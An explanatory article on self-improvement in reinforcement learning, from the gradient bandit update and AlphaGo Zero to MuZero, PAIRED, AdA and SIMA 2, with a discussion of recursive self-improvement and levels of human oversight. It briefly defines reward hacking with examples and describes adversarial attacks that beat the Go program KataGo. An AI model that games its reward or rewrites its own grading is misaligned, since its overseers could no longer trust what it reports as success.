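# Self-improvement without human input in reinforcement learning: how far it goes

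## What reinforcement learning is and what people supply to it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system improves by trial and error. The system makes an attempt, receives a number that measures how well the attempt went, and changes so that better-scoring attempts become more likely. In supervised learning, people collect examples labeled with the right answers, and the system learns to reproduce those answers. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score attempts, not right answers collected in advance.

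Researchers have long seen reinforcement learning as a route to systems that improve without people, because if one program can produce attempts and another can score them, the cycle can run continuously without human involvement. But people do several jobs in such a system, and a claim that a program "taught itself" usually applies to only one or two of them.

### The parts of the cycle

A standard teaching example is an office robot that collects empty drink cans. The robot's control program is the agent. The environment is everything the program cannot change at will, including the office, the cans, and the robot's own battery and motors. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment (here, just whether the battery is high or low) and takes an action: search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or drive home to recharge. The environment then returns a new state and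 a reward, which is always a single number. The robot might earn 1 point per can and lose 3 points whenever the battery dies and a person has to rescue it.

The policy is the part of the system that chooses what to do in each state, usually by giving each action a probability. When the battery is low, for example, the policy might choose to recharge 80% of the time and to search the other 20%. Training changes only the policy.

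An episode is one complete run from start to end, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze. Training aims to maximize the total reward over the episode, so an action that brings a loss now can still be the right one, as when a chess player gives up a piece and wins twenty moves later. Learning is hard when a single reward comes at the end, because the algorithm must estimate how much each of many earlier actions contributed to it. For tasks with no natural end, designers usually discount future rewards, multiplying each by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. The agent also has to explore, because if it always takes the action that has scored best so far, it may never try a better one.

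The same terms apply to language models, the systems behind chatbots. The state is the text so far, an action is the next word or word fragment, and an episode can be one complete answer. The reward comes from a grader, which can be a rule, a set of software tests, another model or a person.

### One update, worked through

An update is the step that turns a reward into a changed policy. The smallest useful case has two actions, A and B, and no states at all. The policy stores a preference $H$ for each action and converts the preferences into probabilities:

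$$\pi(A) = \frac{e^{H(A)}}{e^{H(A)} + e^{H(B)}}$$

With both preferences at 0, each action has probability 0.5. After each attempt, the following rule, which University of Edinburgh course slides present as the gradient bandit algorithm, changes both preferences:

$$H(a) \leftarrow H(a) + \alpha\,(R - \bar{R})\,\big([a = \text{action taken}] - \pi(a)\big)$$

Here $R$ is the reward just received. The baseline $\bar{R}$ is normally the average reward so far, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size. The square bracket equals 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for the other.

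Suppose A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, the baseline is 0.5 and the learning rate is 1. The agent picks A. The reward is 0.5 above the baseline, so the preference for A rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and the preference for B changes by 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25. Putting 0.25 and −0.25 into the first formula gives A a probability of about 0.62.

The result would have been the same if the agent had picked B. B's reward of 0 is 0.5 below the baseline, which lowers B by 0.25 and raises A by 0.25. If the agent picks A twice more and the baseline stays at 0.5, the probability of A rises to 0.71 and then 0.76. The steps shrink as the policy approaches certainty.

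The choice of baseline matters a good deal. Suppose both rewards rise by 100, so that A earns 101 and B earns 100. The agent learns exactly as before if the baseline is 100.5, but if it is 0, a single unlucky pick of B would raise B's preference by 50, lower A's by 50, and leave the agent practically certain to choose the worse action from then on.

Training a large language model changes billions of numbers instead of two, but the methods most often used still make attempts that scored above the baseline more likely and the others less likely. The arithmetic does not depend on what the reward measures. If the two rewards were swapped, the same rule would move the policy to B just as smoothly.

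### What people supply

Even in the toy example, someone chose the two actions, the rewards, the baseline, the learning rate and when to stop. In real systems, human contributions fall into seven categories.

- Example data: the games, demonstrations or texts that people produced and from which a system starts. A base model, which is a language model before any reinforcement learning, has learned to predict a huge body of mostly human-written text.
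- The environment and its rules: the legal moves of a game, the simulator in which a robot practises, the software tools that a language model may use.
- The reward, including whatever grader computes it.
- The tasks and their order. Somebody picks the mathematics problems, and somebody decides whether the easy ones come first.
- The learning algorithm: the update rule, its settings, and the design of the network that it trains.
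- Engineering and computing power. People write the code, repair it when a run crashes at night, and pay for the chips and the electricity.
- The decision to start a training run, to stop it, and to release the result.

Small choices in the reward have large effects. If a robot gets 1 point for leaving a maze and 0 at every other moment, with no discounting, it scores the same whether it gets out after ten steps or ten thousand, so training does not favour speed. Subtracting 1 point per step fixes this. Similarly, if the can-collecting robot had no penalty for being rescued, running its battery flat and waiting for a person would never score worse than driving home to recharge. A designer who rewards a chess program for capturing pieces may get a program that captures pieces and loses games. Researchers call it reward hacking when a program earns a high reward in a way that its designer did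 not intend.

The reward defines the task, so the usual theory places its calculation outside the agent, in the environment, even when both run on the same computer. An agent that could rewrite its reward at will would no longer have a task. This separation is harder to maintain in systems that grade their own answers.

People can remove one of these contributions and keep the others. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned without human games, but people still gave it the rules, the learning algorithm and a great deal of computing power. Removing one contribution can also increase another. For example, a team that stops collecting human examples may use the time it saves to build a better grader.

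### Three claims that share one name

People use "self-improvement" for at least three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that a system improves by training. This is true of any successful reinforcement learning run, including the two-action example, even if people supplied every item on the list above.

A stronger claim is that a system improves with no new human data. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026), a survey of the field, describes "zero-data" training, in which a base model writes its own training problems and people supply none. The base model has already learned from human text, so "zero" refers only to what people add after that point. The claim also leaves open whether people make the other six contributions.

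The strongest claim is recursive self-improvement, which means that a system becomes better at improving itself. In the two-action example, the policy got better three times in a row, but the update rule didn't change and each gain was smaller than the last. If the system had learned from its own experience that a learning rate of 2 would have taken it to 0.73 in the first step, and had adopted that rate, it would have improved the way it improves. The process would be fully recursive only if the better procedure also helped to find the next better one.

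The idea of self-improving machines is much older than today's systems. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected definitions from 1965 onwards. The first is from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Such arguments need a premise linking general ability to the ability to build AI. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers named this premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence, or in some kind of intelligence, always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

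That premise may not hold for a particular system. A program can become superb at Go without getting better at writing learning algorithms. The premise is more plausible for a language model that gets better at programming, since learning algorithms are programs, though writing good code is a different skill from knowing which experiment to run.

Current usage is looser. In June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, distinguished two versions, as Cunningham records. In the "maximalist" version, an AI system can design its own successor autonomously. In the "prosaic" version, the productivity of AI laboratories speeds up and the speed-up compounds. The prosaic version could come true in a company that still employs thousands of people, so evidence for it does little to show whether those people are still needed.

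Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, proposed milestones that address this more directly, and Cunningham's list includes them too. A field reaches "adequacy" when machines can just barely keep it producing without humans. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing all the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise productivity. A training run that continues unattended for a week is relevant at most to adequacy, and only for the narrow job it performs.

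Evidence for recursive self-improvement is thin so far. Wen's *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a September preprint that shares its main title with the July survey, has not been peer reviewed. Wen argues that repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement. By that standard, existing studies show systems that retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next change, but they do not yet show self-improvement that is unrestricted or that reliably accelerates.

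### Who checks the changes

Systems also differ in how closely people watch them improve. Chen and colleagues distinguish three degrees. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change, as when a programmer reads every suggestion from a coding assistant before accepting it. With a human on the loop, an automatic check, such as a test suite or proof checker, determines what counts as an improvement, while people audit the outcomes and control what goes into use. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

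Data and supervision can vary independently. A model might train on problems it wrote itself while an engineer checks the results every morning and can end the run. That setup has a human on the loop but uses no new human data. Conversely, a closed loop could train on an archive of human examples.

Chen and colleagues collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and report that nearly all of them belong to the middle degree, with a human on the loop. Nearly all also study bounded self-refinement, the survey's term for a system improving against a fixed grader outside itself. Open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria for improvement, is rare. Chen and colleagues see a retreat from autonomy in one area. After experiments showed that language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, designers of self-correcting systems went back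 to external checks such as running the code. Reliability improved, which fits the survey's wider argument that the quality of the grader limits how much any loop can improve.

"Nearly all" is a rough figure. Much of the sorting into categories was done by keyword rules applied to titles and abstracts, and a single annotator did the classification and corrections, so agreement between annotators can't be measured. A supplementary search added 379 papers, of which about 54 were judged off topic but remain in the total. Errors of that size are unlikely to overturn such a lopsided result. A bigger problem is that the survey covers only published work, and the companies with the most advanced systems have reasons not to publish everything.

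Yang, quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), expects that a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction, "develop a superintelligence", and would work out the smaller tasks itself. He says people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. The magazine also reports that developers have to check AI-written code line by line because too often it does not work.

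## 1959 to 2018: learning board games by self-play

The first programs that improved by playing against themselves played board games. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Arthur Samuel (1959) described a program that learned to play better than he could in 8 to 10 hours of machine time. It scored each position with a weighted sum of board features and adjusted the weights while playing against a stable copy of itself. Samuel supplied the rules, a general sense of direction and an incomplete list of features. The program learned whether each feature was good or bad and how much it mattered, but it could not add features that Samuel had left out.

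Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, tried doing without the list. TD-Gammon played backgammon with a neural network, a mathematical function containing many numbers that are adjusted during training. The input was the number of checkers at each location, and the output was an estimate of how the game would end. Starting from random numbers, the network chose the moves for both sides and learned from the difference between one estimate and the next. If White's estimated chance of winning rose from 0.5 to 0.6 after a move, training pushed the earlier estimate up towards 0.6 and corrected still earlier ones by smaller amounts. On the last move, the actual result replaced the next estimate.

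The first games were dreadful, often lasting hundreds or thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 to 60. But after 200,000 games, the best network that had started with no knowledge of good play roughly matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used hand-designed features. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's features to the self-taught network, and it became far stronger. Version 2.1, which included those features, lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

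### AlphaGo and the human games

Go was harder. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, no scientist had found successful rules of thumb for the game, so programs had to learn that knowledge from data. Early versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo started by learning from thousands of games played by human amateurs and professionals (DeepMind, 2017).

AlphaGo had two networks. The policy network learned to predict the moves of human experts, and reinforcement learning then refined it. The value network learned to predict the winner of games that the policy network played against itself. A tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies, used the policy network to pick moves worth examining and the value network to help judge the resulting positions. This program beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a larger version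 beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Much of AlphaGo's training was already self-play, but it started from a network trained on human games.

### AlphaGo Zero, step by step

In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues presented AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The program started from random play and trained without human games. It uses one network with adjustable numbers $\theta$. The network takes a position $s$ and the moves that led to it, and returns a list $\mathbf{p}$ of probabilities for every move and a value $v$ from −1 (the player to move will lose) to +1 (that player will win).

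Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds in total. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows one line of play, at every step taking the move $a$ with the highest sum

$$Q(s,a) + U(s,a), \qquad U(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through that move. $U$ is a bonus that depends on $P$, the probability the network gave the move, and on $N$, the number of times the search has already tried it. Early on, the bonus steers the search to moves with high $P$. The bonus shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so later the search mostly tries moves that have led to good positions. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the search includes that value in the average for every move that led there.

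After the last simulation, the program converts the visit counts into a second list of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. These usually favor much stronger moves than $\mathbf{p}$ does, because the search has examined the opponent's replies. For example, a capture may have a high probability in $\mathbf{p}$ but a low one in $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ because the simulations found a reply that refutes it.

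The program chooses its moves for both sides from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, with some randomness so that the games differ. (In backgammon the dice provide variety for free.) When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and every position in it gets a label $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

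$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the search's. The third, with a weight $c$ of only 0.0001, penalises large values in $\theta$, which discourages the network from memorising the games it has just seen.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The second term is then 1.19, and it would fall to 0.64 if the network matched the search exactly. If the network also predicted a value of 0.5 and the player won, the first term adds 0.25. Training raises the predicted value and the probability of the second move, so next time the network gives a high probability, without search, to a move that previously took 1,600 simulations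 to find.

The next search starts from better suggestions, looks further along good lines of play, and produces better targets again. Every 1,000 training steps, a new version of the network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it in self-play if it wins more than 55% of them. The loop can continue only as long as the search plays better than the network alone. In AlphaGo Zero, the search was still far better at the end. The final program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

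### Results, and the comparison with human games

The first run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 under the conditions of Lee's match in Seoul. A second run, with a larger network, lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. AlphaGo Zero then beat AlphaGo Master, which had won 60–0 online against top professionals, by 89 games to 11.

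After 3 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero grabbed stones greedily, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its play showed the fundamentals of territory and of keeping groups alive. It found several standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variants that were previously unknown. It learned ladders, a capturing pattern that people learn in their first lessons, surprisingly late.

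Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported that the computer scientist Satinder Singh, in a commentary published with the paper, concluded that systems based on reinforcement learning can do much better than those that rely on human expertise. The most direct evidence comes from an identical network that Silver and colleagues trained to imitate human players. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves and the results of their games, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

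That experiment compares self-play with pure imitation, though, not with imitation followed by self-play. AlphaGo Master is closer to the latter, since it used the same learning algorithm but started from human games. But it also used hand-designed features, so the 89–11 result can't show how much the human games helped or hurt. It does show that a program could reach the top level of play without human games.

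Some of the improvement over earlier versions came from people engineering a better network. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on one fixed set of self-play games. Switching to a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added around 600 more.

### AlphaZero: one algorithm for three games

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it removed several features that had suited only Go. AlphaGo Zero had exploited the fact that a Go position means the same when rotated or reflected. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move only forward, so AlphaZero did not use it, even in Go. It predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning, to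 allow for draws. It also dropped the 400-game test and continually updated a single network. It used the same search settings for all three games, except that the amount of random exploration depended on the typical number of legal moves.

AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after 4 hours of training, the shogi champion Elmo in under 2, and the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol after 8. In 100-game matches it then scored as follows:

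| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (3-day run) | 60 | – | 40 |

The training times were short, but the training took a great deal of computing. DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 specialised chips, so 4 hours amounts to 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. The algorithm was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so each trained network could play only one.

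*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. AlphaZero rediscovered the twelve most popular human chess openings without seeing a human game. Researchers later tried to extract concepts from it that people could learn.

### How much human knowledge remained

AlphaGo Zero's run continued without human intervention, but people had prepared a good deal beforehand:

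- The exact rules. The search needs them to know which moves are legal and what position each one produces.
- A perfect win signal. The program used Tromp-Taylor scoring, a version of the rules that gives a definite winner for any final position.
- The board encoding. The network received the position as a 19 × 19 image, seen from the side of the player to move.
- The search method. Programmers had developed Monte Carlo tree search for Go years earlier.
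- The settings. The network design came from image recognition, and DeepMind tuned the search settings before the first run and again before the second.

Self-play removed the human example data entirely. It also replaced much of the human choice of tasks, since the program faced a harder opponent each time it improved, but the other human contributions remained.

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objected to the phrase "without human knowledge" and to DeepMind's claim that the program started as a blank slate. Programmers built in its tree search, which it did not learn in training, and convolution, a network structure that applies the same pattern detector everywhere on the board. Even the decision to drop Go's symmetries for chess depended on people knowing how the games differ. Most of the AlphaGo Zero team, which included Fan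 Hui, knew Go well. Marcus pointed out that an earlier DeepMind system for Atari video games was closer to a blank slate, because it had no tree search and nobody gave it the rules. He concluded that AlphaGo Zero showed the power of "building in the right stuff to begin with".

Marcus is right about the title but less right about the result. The paper's abstract makes the narrower claim that the program used no human data, guidance or domain knowledge "beyond game rules", and its Methods section lists the remaining Go knowledge. Everything on that list describes the game itself rather than how to play it well, which Samuel's features and the human games had supplied. AlphaZero's results also address part of the objection. If tree search were disguised Go knowledge, the same search with nearly the same settings should not have beaten the best programs in chess and shogi.

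It is still knowledge about a kind of problem. Marcus expected these mechanisms to work for two-player games with full information, no chance and a strict winner and loser, and to become less effective on problems less like these. Silver and colleagues likewise describe their approach as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of that kind. MuZero, a successor from 2019, learned its own model of the rules.

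Marcus said he would be astonished if a version without convolution, or something similar, did as well with comparable training time. There is now some evidence on this. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program by self-play with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. They estimate that it reached top human level when allowed a very large search. But it learned more slowly and played worse than a convolutional program with the same computing budget, so convolution looks very useful but not essential.

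### Why self-play suits these games

Three features of board games make this loop work. The first is that they can be simulated exactly. A computer can play millions of games under the same rules as a real match, so nothing the program learns depends on errors in the simulator. A robot that practises in software may learn behaviour that does depend on such errors.

The rules of a board game also determine the winner, so a reward computed from them can reward exactly what the designers want, which is winning. A program rewarded only for winning gains nothing from captures that lead to a loss.

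In self-play, the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so a program wins about half its games even when it plays terribly, and some moves score above average and others below. A beginner that played only champions would lose every game. Every reward would then equal the average, and an update like the one in the two-action example would change nothing.

Idealised versions of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training has no such guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, learning to beat your latest opponent can make you lose to an older one, and researchers had worried that self-play would cycle through strategies in this way without improving. AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly, which seemed to rule this out for Go.

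### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play in AlphaZero's style. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it looked for moves that worked against this particular opponent. The adversary started with random weights and would have lost almost every game, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and then raised the difficulty.

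The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early and lose on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues blocked this strategy with a simple rule about passing, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

They repeated the attack against the repaired program and found something worse. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence until late in the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% of KataGo's computing budget. The results depend on how many simulations, or "visits", KataGo runs before each move:

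| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search (passing rule on) | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 (passing rule on) | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Searching 10 million visits can take over an hour per move. More search helps, but not enough to be a practical defence.

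The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but human amateurs beat the adversary. KataGo's strength was supposed to have ruled out this rock-paper-scissors pattern. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper studied the adversary's games, then used its attack without computer assistance to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, including one in which the bot had a nine-stone head start. Other players have since used the same attack on several other leading Go programs.

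KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. This protected KataGo against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against it at 32 visits. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions and two other defences. KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, with over twice as much of this special training, still lost most games to newly trained attackers. One attacker won 56% of games against the May network at 65,536 visits. The second defence was nine automated rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to learn. The final defender beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 visits. That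 attacker won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence did make it harder to train a successful attacker with little computing power. The attacker from the last round, trained with about a quarter of the defender's computing power, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

The third defence, the transformer-based program, lost 78% of games to an adapted attacker, even at 65,536 visits. The weakness therefore doesn't seem to depend on convolution, though most of the many Go programs that share it use convolution.

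Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely remaining cause, because training a program only against itself does little to encourage exploration of positions that both sides misjudge in the same way. Neither player exploits the mistake, and ratings from games between similar programs do not reveal it. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since their experiments cannot separate the effect of self-play from a general weakness of neural networks. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind had done for the video game StarCraft II, but they did not test this in Go.

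## 2019 to 2025: learning the rules, the tasks and the learning algorithm

AlphaZero learned without human games, but people programmed the rules of each game, chose the games, and wrote the formula that turned results into better play. Between 2019 and 2025, researchers, most of them at DeepMind, automated part of each job.

### MuZero: planning with a learned model

AlphaZero's search relied on an exact simulator of the game. Programmers can write one for chess, but nobody has one for a robot in a kitchen. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with a model that the program learns from its own games. Their program, MuZero, has three parts, all of them neural networks:

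- The representation function turns what the program has observed, such as recent board positions or screen images, into an internal state, which is a large array of numbers.
- The dynamics function takes an internal state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next internal state.
- The prediction function takes an internal state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network did.

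Before a move in Go, MuZero applies the representation function once, to the real board. It then simulates a move with the dynamics function, evaluates the resulting state with the prediction function, and continues from there. The search is otherwise much like AlphaZero's. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games.

For training, MuZero takes a stretch of a game it has already played, runs its model forward 5 steps using the moves it really made, and compares the predictions with what happened:

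$$l = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\,l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\boldsymbol{\pi}_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}^k)\Big] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Each $l$ in the bracket measures one kind of error. The first compares the predicted reward $r$ with the real reward $u$. The other two work as in AlphaGo Zero's loss, except that in Atari, where games can last half an hour, the target $z$ combines the next few rewards with a later estimate from the search.

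This formula does not require the internal state to look like a board or a screen, so the model can ignore the clouds in a video game if they never affect the score. Many earlier learned models were built to predict whole images, and they played Atari worse than programs that did no planning.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where a human tester scores 100%. The previous best program, R2D2, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games. A second version, which reused old games by searching them again with the newest network, reached a median of 731% with about 1% of the data.

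MuZero's learned model was very accurate in Go. MuZero had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, yet it played about as well as AlphaZero, which used the exact rules, when both searched for 10 seconds. In Atari, more search helped only a little and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate there.

According to the paper's abstract, MuZero achieved this "without any knowledge of the game rules". This is nearly true of the search, but not of the whole system. Programmed rules still produced each new position in the training games and determined the winner. MuZero also received the list of legal moves for the current position, and had to learn which moves were legal only for positions further ahead in its search. Its input was the last 8 positions in Go and shogi, but the last 100 in chess. Schrittwieser and colleagues chose the longer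 history so that MuZero could predict draws correctly, which required knowing how chess games are drawn.

People also chose the reward, the search method and the kind of model. The model allowed only one outcome per action, so it could not represent chance events. The method did not directly cover games with hidden information, such as poker.

### AlphaStar: starting from human replays

StarCraft II has hidden information too. Players manage an economy and an army in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own units. DeepMind built AlphaStar to play it in the same year as MuZero, but went back to using human examples. According to Google DeepMind (2019), the network first learned by imitating anonymised human games released by the publisher, Blizzard. With imitation alone, it beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games.

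The second stage was reinforcement learning in a league of programs that played each other. New competitors repeatedly branched off from existing ones, so each program faced many strategies and not just its own. The resulting paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, reports a rating above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. The league ran without human intervention, but its initial agents had learned from human games, according to a second post by Google DeepMind (2019), from October.

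AlphaStar probably started from human replays because random play explores StarCraft poorly. Two random Go players will eventually fill the board and one will win under the rules, so even their first, terrible games contain some information about good moves. Two random StarCraft players would hardly ever build an army, let alone destroy a base, and if one did win, it would be hard to tell which of thousands of clicks had mattered. Human replays gave AlphaStar a starting point from which games had meaningful results. We can't tell from AlphaStar whether a program could reach the same level from random play with enough computing.

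### PAIRED: a network that designs the exercises

In self-play, the opponent keeps the difficulty about right. An agent that learns to find its way through mazes has no opponent, so it needs another source of mazes that are neither trivial nor impossible. Random generation mostly produces scattered blocks and rarely a real maze. Another approach is to train a second network to build mazes in which the agent fails, but that network soon learns to wall in the goal, which makes the maze unsolvable.

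Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, solved this by adding a third network. In their method, PAIRED, an "adversary" builds the maze by placing the start, the goal and the obstacles one at a time. The "protagonist", the agent that people actually want to train, then attempts the maze, and so does an "antagonist", a second agent that learns alongside it. The adversary's reward is the difference between their scores, which approximates what decision theorists call regret:

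$$\text{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi^P, \pi^A) = U^{\theta}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta}(\pi^P)$$

Here $\theta$ describes the maze, $\pi^P$ and $\pi^A$ are the policies of the protagonist and the antagonist, and $U^{\theta}$ is the total reward a policy earns in that maze. The antagonist's reward is also the regret, and the protagonist's reward is the negative regret.

Suppose that reaching the goal earns up to 1 point, with less for slower solutions, and that the two agents currently score as follows:

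| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wall with one gap | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Long winding corridor | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The wall with one gap gives the adversary the highest reward. Once the protagonist learns to find the gap and scores 0.7, the regret of that maze falls to 0.1 and the corridor becomes the better choice, so the difficulty rises without anyone writing a schedule. If the adversary were rewarded simply for the protagonist's failure, no maze would give it a higher reward than the one with the walled-in goal.

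In the experiments, both agents attempt each maze several times. Dennis and colleagues subtract the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score, which gives a less noisy signal.

They then tested the protagonists on human-designed mazes that were not used in training. Agents trained with PAIRED did best but still failed more often than they succeeded, solving one hard maze, Labyrinth, in 40% of attempts and another, Maze, in 18%. Agents trained against a purely hostile adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither.

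A second test used a simulated hopping robot, with an adversary that pushed on its joints. When the experimenters removed the limits on how hard the adversary could push, a hostile one drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task possible.

Dennis and colleagues prove that if the networks reach an equilibrium, with the adversary and antagonist acting as one team, the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. But training several networks against each other may never reach such an equilibrium. The antagonist is also only a stand-in for the best possible player. If a maze is solvable but neither agent can solve it, its estimated regret is zero, just like that of a maze with no solution, so the adversary gets no reward for building it.

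The designer still decides what a maze can contain and what counts as success. PAIRED's adversary could arrange blocks, but it could not add new kinds of objects, such as a locked door and a key.

### AdA: a larger space of tasks

DeepMind tried a much larger space of tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a simulated 3D world where a task combines a game, a world to play it in, and possibly other players. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, extended XLand with rules that change how objects behave. One rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they come close together. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to find them by experiment. The system allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, and the team drew 25 billion of them in advance by combining 50,000 worlds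 with 500,000 games.

The agent, AdA, gets several tries at each task and remembers earlier tries. Its network stops changing after training, so any improvement between tries on a new task comes entirely from memory. In a typical test, AdA experiments with combinations of objects until it finds one that works, then repeats it more quickly.

Most random tasks are far too easy or too hard for AdA to learn from, so the team tried two automatic ways to select tasks. One runs both AdA and a policy that does nothing on each new task, and uses their scores to decide whether to train on it. The other estimates AdA's regret on each task and keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimates. Both did much better than random selection, and the archive did best.

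AdA improved with extra tries on more than 80% of a test set of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 hand-written tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players did. The players reported lag in the game, so the comparison is more reliable for speed of improvement than for final scores. In one task that people solved but AdA did not, the player had to use one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so AdA had little chance to learn about them.

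AdA selected its training tasks from a space that people had written, including the language for the goals. That language made scoring simple because every XLand goal is a condition that the software can check exactly, such as whether two objects are near each other. AdA received a reward only while the condition held.

### SIMA 2: a language model sets and scores the tasks

Commercial video games don't offer such checks. A program that plays one sees only the screen and gets no signal telling it whether it has completed a task such as "gather the berries". In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's SIMA Team had a language model both set the tasks and judge the results. The agent is a version of Google's Gemini model that looks at the screen and operates a keyboard and mouse.

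Its initial training relied heavily on people. Most of the data was recorded human play with instructions attached. In one arrangement, one participant gave live instructions while another carried them out. Reinforcement learning followed, mainly on tasks that paid participants had suggested. This preparation was necessary, since two Gemini models without it succeeded at only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in the training games.

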